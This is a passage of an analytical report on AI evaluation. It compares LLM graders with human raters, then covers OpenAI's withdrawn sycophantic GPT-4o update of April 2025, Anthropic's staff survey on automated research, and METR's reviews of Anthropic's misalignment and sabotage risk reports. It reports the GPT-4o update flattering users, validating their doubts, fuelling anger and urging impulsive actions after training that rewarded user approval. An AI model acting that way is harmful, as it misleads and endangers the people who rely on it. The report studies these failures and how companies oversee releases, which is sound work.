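| Questions about how articles frame climate change | 4 trained raters | 5 of 6 |
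| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained raters | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support that chatbots gave queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Comparisons of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

Adding four rated examples to the prompt let two models pass on summaries, but none passed on MT-Bench. Within the skin lesion task, the models passed for colour but struggled with shape. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current graders.

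Failing the test doesn't always mean a model judges worse than people. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time. Each comparison had only about two raters on average, so with one left out, the standard was usually a single opinion. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement among raters makes a pass less likely, and suggest that testers treat it as a possible sign of problems with the raters or their instructions.

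Large projects often divide the items among many raters, which makes this test hard to use. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it by repeatedly drawing a few human ratings for each item and replacing one with the model's. The model passes if agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough.

A grader that passes either test still needs its scores corrected, because graders that agree with people equally often can differ in leniency, as on HealthBench. Correction can also let testers collect somewhat fewer human ratings when they use a grader that fails the replacement test.

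### Random samples and sound ratings

The correction works only if the rated answers are representative of all the answers. Suppose the grader passes 80% of the 10,000 answers. Half of the answers are long, and the grader's pass rate is 24 points too high on those and 4 points too high on the short ones, for an average of 14. If people rate only short answers because those take less time, the correction is 4 points and the estimate is 76% when it should be 66%. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this error, because it measures only the variation within the sample.

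Boyeau and colleagues offer a modified method for samples that differ from the full set in known ways. Arena-style rankings pose a further problem when earlier votes influence which models voters compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) states that most existing methods assume no such influence, and proposes a method that allows for it.

The human ratings also have to be right on average. Random mistakes only make the estimate less precise, but mistakes that most raters share shift it. If the raters in the example miss errors, as the programmers who accepted wrong code locations did, and wrongly pass a tenth of all the answers, the true pass rate is about 56% rather than 66%. A grader that correctly failed those answers would appear too strict, and the correction would raise its scores to match the raters'. Rating 2,000 answers instead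 of 200 would narrow the confidence interval, but it would still centre on about 66%.

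## Decisions to release a model when tests and staff judgement are weighed together

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. Many of the users who tried the update before its release had liked it and missed this fault. Some of the company's own testers had sensed that something was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' approval.

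### The launch and withdrawal of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and does not mention the testers' doubts. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, includes them. Willison, who had criticised the first account as "relatively thin", welcomed the second as a much fuller explanation.

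OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having them write answers and rewarding those that score well on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked useful on their own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

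Before the launch, the company had the following evidence.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions, covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers' conversations with the model | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
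| Test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

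The release to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

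### User approval as both the target and the test

OpenAI described its choice as between good test results and its testers' "subjective flags". But the A/B test also depended on human judgement, since it counted things like thumbs-up ratings and preferences between two answers. Like Arena's votes, its results were affected by whatever users overlooked. The conflict was therefore partly between users, who knew what they liked, and testers, who also knew the Model Spec. This is OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and it discourages sycophancy.

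The A/B test was also a weak check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then used the same kind of data to test whether users liked it. The model was therefore likely to score well whether its answers had improved or had only become more flattering. The same problem arises when developers train a translation system on the metric used to evaluate it.

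Timing made the problem worse, because someone who asks about a business plan may enjoy the praise and press thumbs-up, then learn months later that the plan was bad. In its first account, OpenAI accepted that it had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

None of the offline tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI could not have fixed this by giving some of them more weight. Before launch, only the testers' comments pointed towards the problem, though they did not identify it.

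### How much a tester's unease should count

OpenAI wrote its account after it knew the outcome, which makes the testers' comments look like a clearer warning than they probably seemed at the time. "Slightly off" could describe a harmless change in style. Nobody outside the company knows how often testers had expressed similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so one correct warning is little evidence of how reliable the testers are.

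Suppose OpenAI considers 100 updates, of which 10 are harmful. Testers feel uneasy about 8 of the harmful updates and 27 of the 90 harmless ones, so only 8 of their 35 warnings, or 23%, are right. Blocking every update that makes them uneasy would stop most of the harmful ones but also 30% of the harmless ones.

Such a rule could still be worth adopting. Delaying all 35 updates prevents 8 harmful releases but causes 27 needless delays, so the rule is worthwhile if a harmful release does more than 27/8, or about 3.4, times as much damage as a needless delay. For a product with hundreds of millions of users that people consult about their health and personal lives, the ratio could easily be higher. The decision therefore depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does, as well as on how often the testers are right.

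Before deciding, OpenAI could also have asked the testers for the conversations that felt wrong, written similar prompts, and compared the old and new versions on them. A few days of this could have turned a vague impression into a measurement of sycophancy, or shown that the testers merely disliked the new tone. A short delay for checks is also much less disruptive than cancelling an update, so even a fairly unreliable warning would justify it.

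### What OpenAI promised to change

In the second account, OpenAI promises to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, using both quantitative and qualitative evidence. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (stating invented things as fact) can now block a launch. Previously, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to decide on launches. It also committed to blocking launches because of qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

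OpenAI also said it was building tests for sycophancy into its release process, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and might let volunteers try some updates early. It promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

These commitments allow testers' findings to stop a release, but they don't specify how many testers must object, how serious the objection must be or who settles a dispute. Two managers could both follow them and make opposite decisions about another model that "felt" slightly off.

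Both accounts appeared within a week of the withdrawal, too early to show whether the changes worked. Less sycophancy in later models would suggest that the new tests or training methods had helped, but not that testers had gained influence. Measuring their influence would require a record of every case in which testers objected while the other results looked good, including the launches that OpenAI delayed or cancelled. The record would also show how often testers raised false alarms.

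### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Staff judgement has had a more formal role at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy defines thresholds of dangerous ability and requires stricter precautions for models that reach them. One threshold concerns the automation of AI research, because models that could do this work might speed up AI development so much that people could not manage the risks.

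Anthropic had tested for this ability with research tasks that a program can score, but models began to do so well on them that a result could no longer rule the ability out, even though scores could still rise. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card (a published report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for a task in which models speed up the training of a language model. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved an average speed-up of 17 times, Opus 4.6 34 times and Mythos Preview 52 times. These figures rank the models but do not show whether any could do a researcher's job.

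Anthropic therefore also asked its staff. Its system card for Opus 4.5 included an employee survey alongside two sets of research tasks. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a survey of 16 employees became the main basis for concluding that the model had not reached the threshold. The best account of this decision is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

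The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). The answer that implied the least risk was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

METR recounts that, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

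METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it wrote two versions of its review, one for the original text and one that allowed for the correction.

According to *Section 2*, one of the 18 respondents to the survey for Mythos Preview thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of scaffolding work. A reader could treat the one positive answer as an outlier or as a serious warning, depending on what that person had seen the model do.

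### The case for asking people who use the model

Researchers who work with a model every day see faults that an automatically scored task can miss. For Mythos Preview, *Section 2* reports that one of the model's main weaknesses compared with senior researchers was managing its own work over a week, which a short task with a fixed goal cannot test. Anthropic employees also know what an entry-level researcher there does, so they can compare the model with the whole job.

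Outside testers saw similar weaknesses when they read a model's work. In June 2026, METR tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. On a separate, open-ended research task, the testers saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information before giving a confident answer.

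This is a good argument for collecting staff opinions, but it applies less well to the question about Opus 4.6. Respondents had to predict what the model could do after three months of improvements to its tools, and daily use does not directly reveal that. METR was especially doubtful about these predictions when they came from people who had spent little time with the model, and it asked Anthropic to describe respondents' access in more detail in future.

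### Objections to the survey

METR classified its objections by severity. A "significant" issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but did not change METR's view of the report's main conclusion.

| Objection | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers every chance from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| People may be poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
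| Anthropic followed up only answers that implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low estimates | Minor |

The first objection is the most damaging. The survey would have recorded the same unanimous answer whether all 16 people thought the chance was 1% or 40%. A 40% chance of crossing a danger threshold within three months would hardly support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

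The second objection is based on METR's trial in which developers misjudged their own speed. The trial did not test forecasts about a model, so it does not show in which direction Anthropic's staff might be wrong. But the staff had no published record of accuracy that could answer the objection.

METR was probably right to treat the small sample as a lesser problem, because a larger survey would not correct a mistake that most of the staff shared. The survey could still have missed a minority view. If 18% of comparable employees thought the model would meet the threshold, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

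Anthropic's follow-up could shift the result even if nobody felt pressured. Some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" may also have misread the threshold, or might have changed their minds on reflection, but Anthropic had no reason to contact them, so corrections could move the result in only one direction. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. It would be fairer to ask all 16 people to reconsider, preferably in writing, and to publish both sets of answers.

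The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, so they had a stake in the result. This could have led some to understate the risk, but an employee worried about safety might have overstated it. An anonymous survey would reduce any pressure to please colleagues, but Anthropic could not then ask individuals what they meant.

METR's other significant objections were to the argument built on the survey. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for dangerous research in other fields without explicitly arguing that AI research would be automated first. The survey question also covered only whether a model could replace a researcher. If a model did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still accelerate greatly, even if every respondent truthfully answered "unlikely".

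In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for such decisions was breaking down. Mowshowitz also objected that outside testers had only days to examine the model.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's conclusions

Outsiders have reviewed some of these judgements since October 2025. That month, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of harmful independent action by the company's models at very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on interviews with key Anthropic employees.

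In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, published in May 2026, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It added that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Its own tests persuaded it, along with the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field during months of public use. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it cannot show that the company had good enough grounds at the time.

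Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. One section concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, so they provided little reassurance about the newest models.

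Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

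By this reasoning, the conclusion depends heavily on how capable the models are. Yet METR's tests in June had failed to put an upper limit on the abilities of Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers. The judgement that its abilities were limited therefore had to rest partly on trends, observed mistakes and information from Anthropic. That judgement may well have been correct, but this kind of judgement will become harder to defend as models improve.

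The October review was also fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but they report that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change while the company checked their draft.

METR had much more access for its November report on automated research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The report again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning should come before serious danger. Knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold may therefore not settle whether it is safe to release.

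A companion study assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The question about replacing a researcher could miss this kind of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors, so readers cannot fully check METR's conclusions.

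Outside reviewers may also depend on the staff whose judgement they are meant to check. In September, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own. If the employees who provided the information had misjudged the model, METR could have repeated their mistake.

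Comparing a new model with an older one can also reduce the number of fresh judgements needed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) notes that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already rated very low. This shortcut is reasonable when the two models are similar, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

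### Who could overrule whom

In both releases, the company overrode or reinterpreted the doubts of a minority of its own staff.

| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective tests | Generally good, but none for sycophancy | Mostly saturated |
| Staff doubts | Some testers said the model felt off | Five of 16 did not initially answer "unlikely" |
| Company's response | Gave more weight to users' approval | Contacted the five and reported that none thought the model met the threshold |
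| Power of the doubters to stop the release | None described | None described |
| Rule written beforehand | Safety tests could block a launch; testers' doubts had no set weight | Written threshold; no stated number of answers that would count as crossing it |
| Later evidence | Withdrawn within days | No credible reports of automated research after months of use |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a tested way to tell a useful warning from a false alarm. With the same procedures, OpenAI could have been right and Anthropic wrong, so the outcomes alone don't show that OpenAI should have listened to its testers or that Anthropic was right to discount the five answers.

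METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but it had no power over the release. Its official review of the Opus 4.6 report began in March, a month after the launch, and Anthropic could veto publication. The terms have since changed. Akinai (2026), writing in the Japanese news media, reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team in October, and gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. This makes it harder for the company to suppress an unwelcome conclusion, but it does not give METR the power to stop a launch.

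A written rule also gives limited protection if the company that wrote it can change it. The August risk report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that the policy's third version abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change fixes such a mistake or just suits the company. It would help them if the company dated each change and applied the old and new thresholds to the same model.

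### Rules for a conflict between tests and judgement

A company could decide in advance how many objections are enough to delay a release. Suppose ten testers work independently, and each objects to 5% of harmless updates and 30% of harmful ones. If one objection is enough, the company would delay about 40% of harmless updates and 97% of harmful ones. If two are required, it would delay about 9% of harmless updates and 85% of harmful ones.

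| Objections needed for a delay | Harmless updates delayed | Harmful updates delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 97% |
| Two | 9% | 85% |
| Six (a majority) | Almost none | 5% |

In this example, requiring two objections avoids most false alarms and still catches most harmful updates. A majority rule misses nearly all the harmful updates because only a few testers notice each problem. A majority rule would have the same weakness in a staff survey if only a few people had used the model for the kind of work where it was most capable.

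The figures are invented, and real testers are not fully independent, since they talk to one another and may miss the same problems. Companies could estimate the real rates by recording each tester's opinion before the A/B results arrive and comparing it with what happens after release. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so collecting enough cases would take time. The company could add cases by having new testers try old versions, including the withdrawn one, without telling them which had caused trouble.

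Anthropic's question included a deadline, which makes the answers easier to check. Three months after the survey, the company could have asked whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, was doing an entry-level researcher's work. Someone would still have had to judge what counted as a replacement, and by then most staff would probably have moved on to a newer model. But if respondents had given their forecasts as percentages, Anthropic could have started to learn whose to trust.

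Testers' objections could lead to an investigation instead of an automatic veto. The rule would need to name an investigator, preferably someone not responsible for the launch date, set a time limit, and state what happens if nobody has explained the testers' unease by then. OpenAI could reverse its update in about a day, so a limited release with close attention to complaints might have been acceptable. A company that fears its model has crossed a danger threshold has more reason to wait, because restoring the previous version may not undo the harm.
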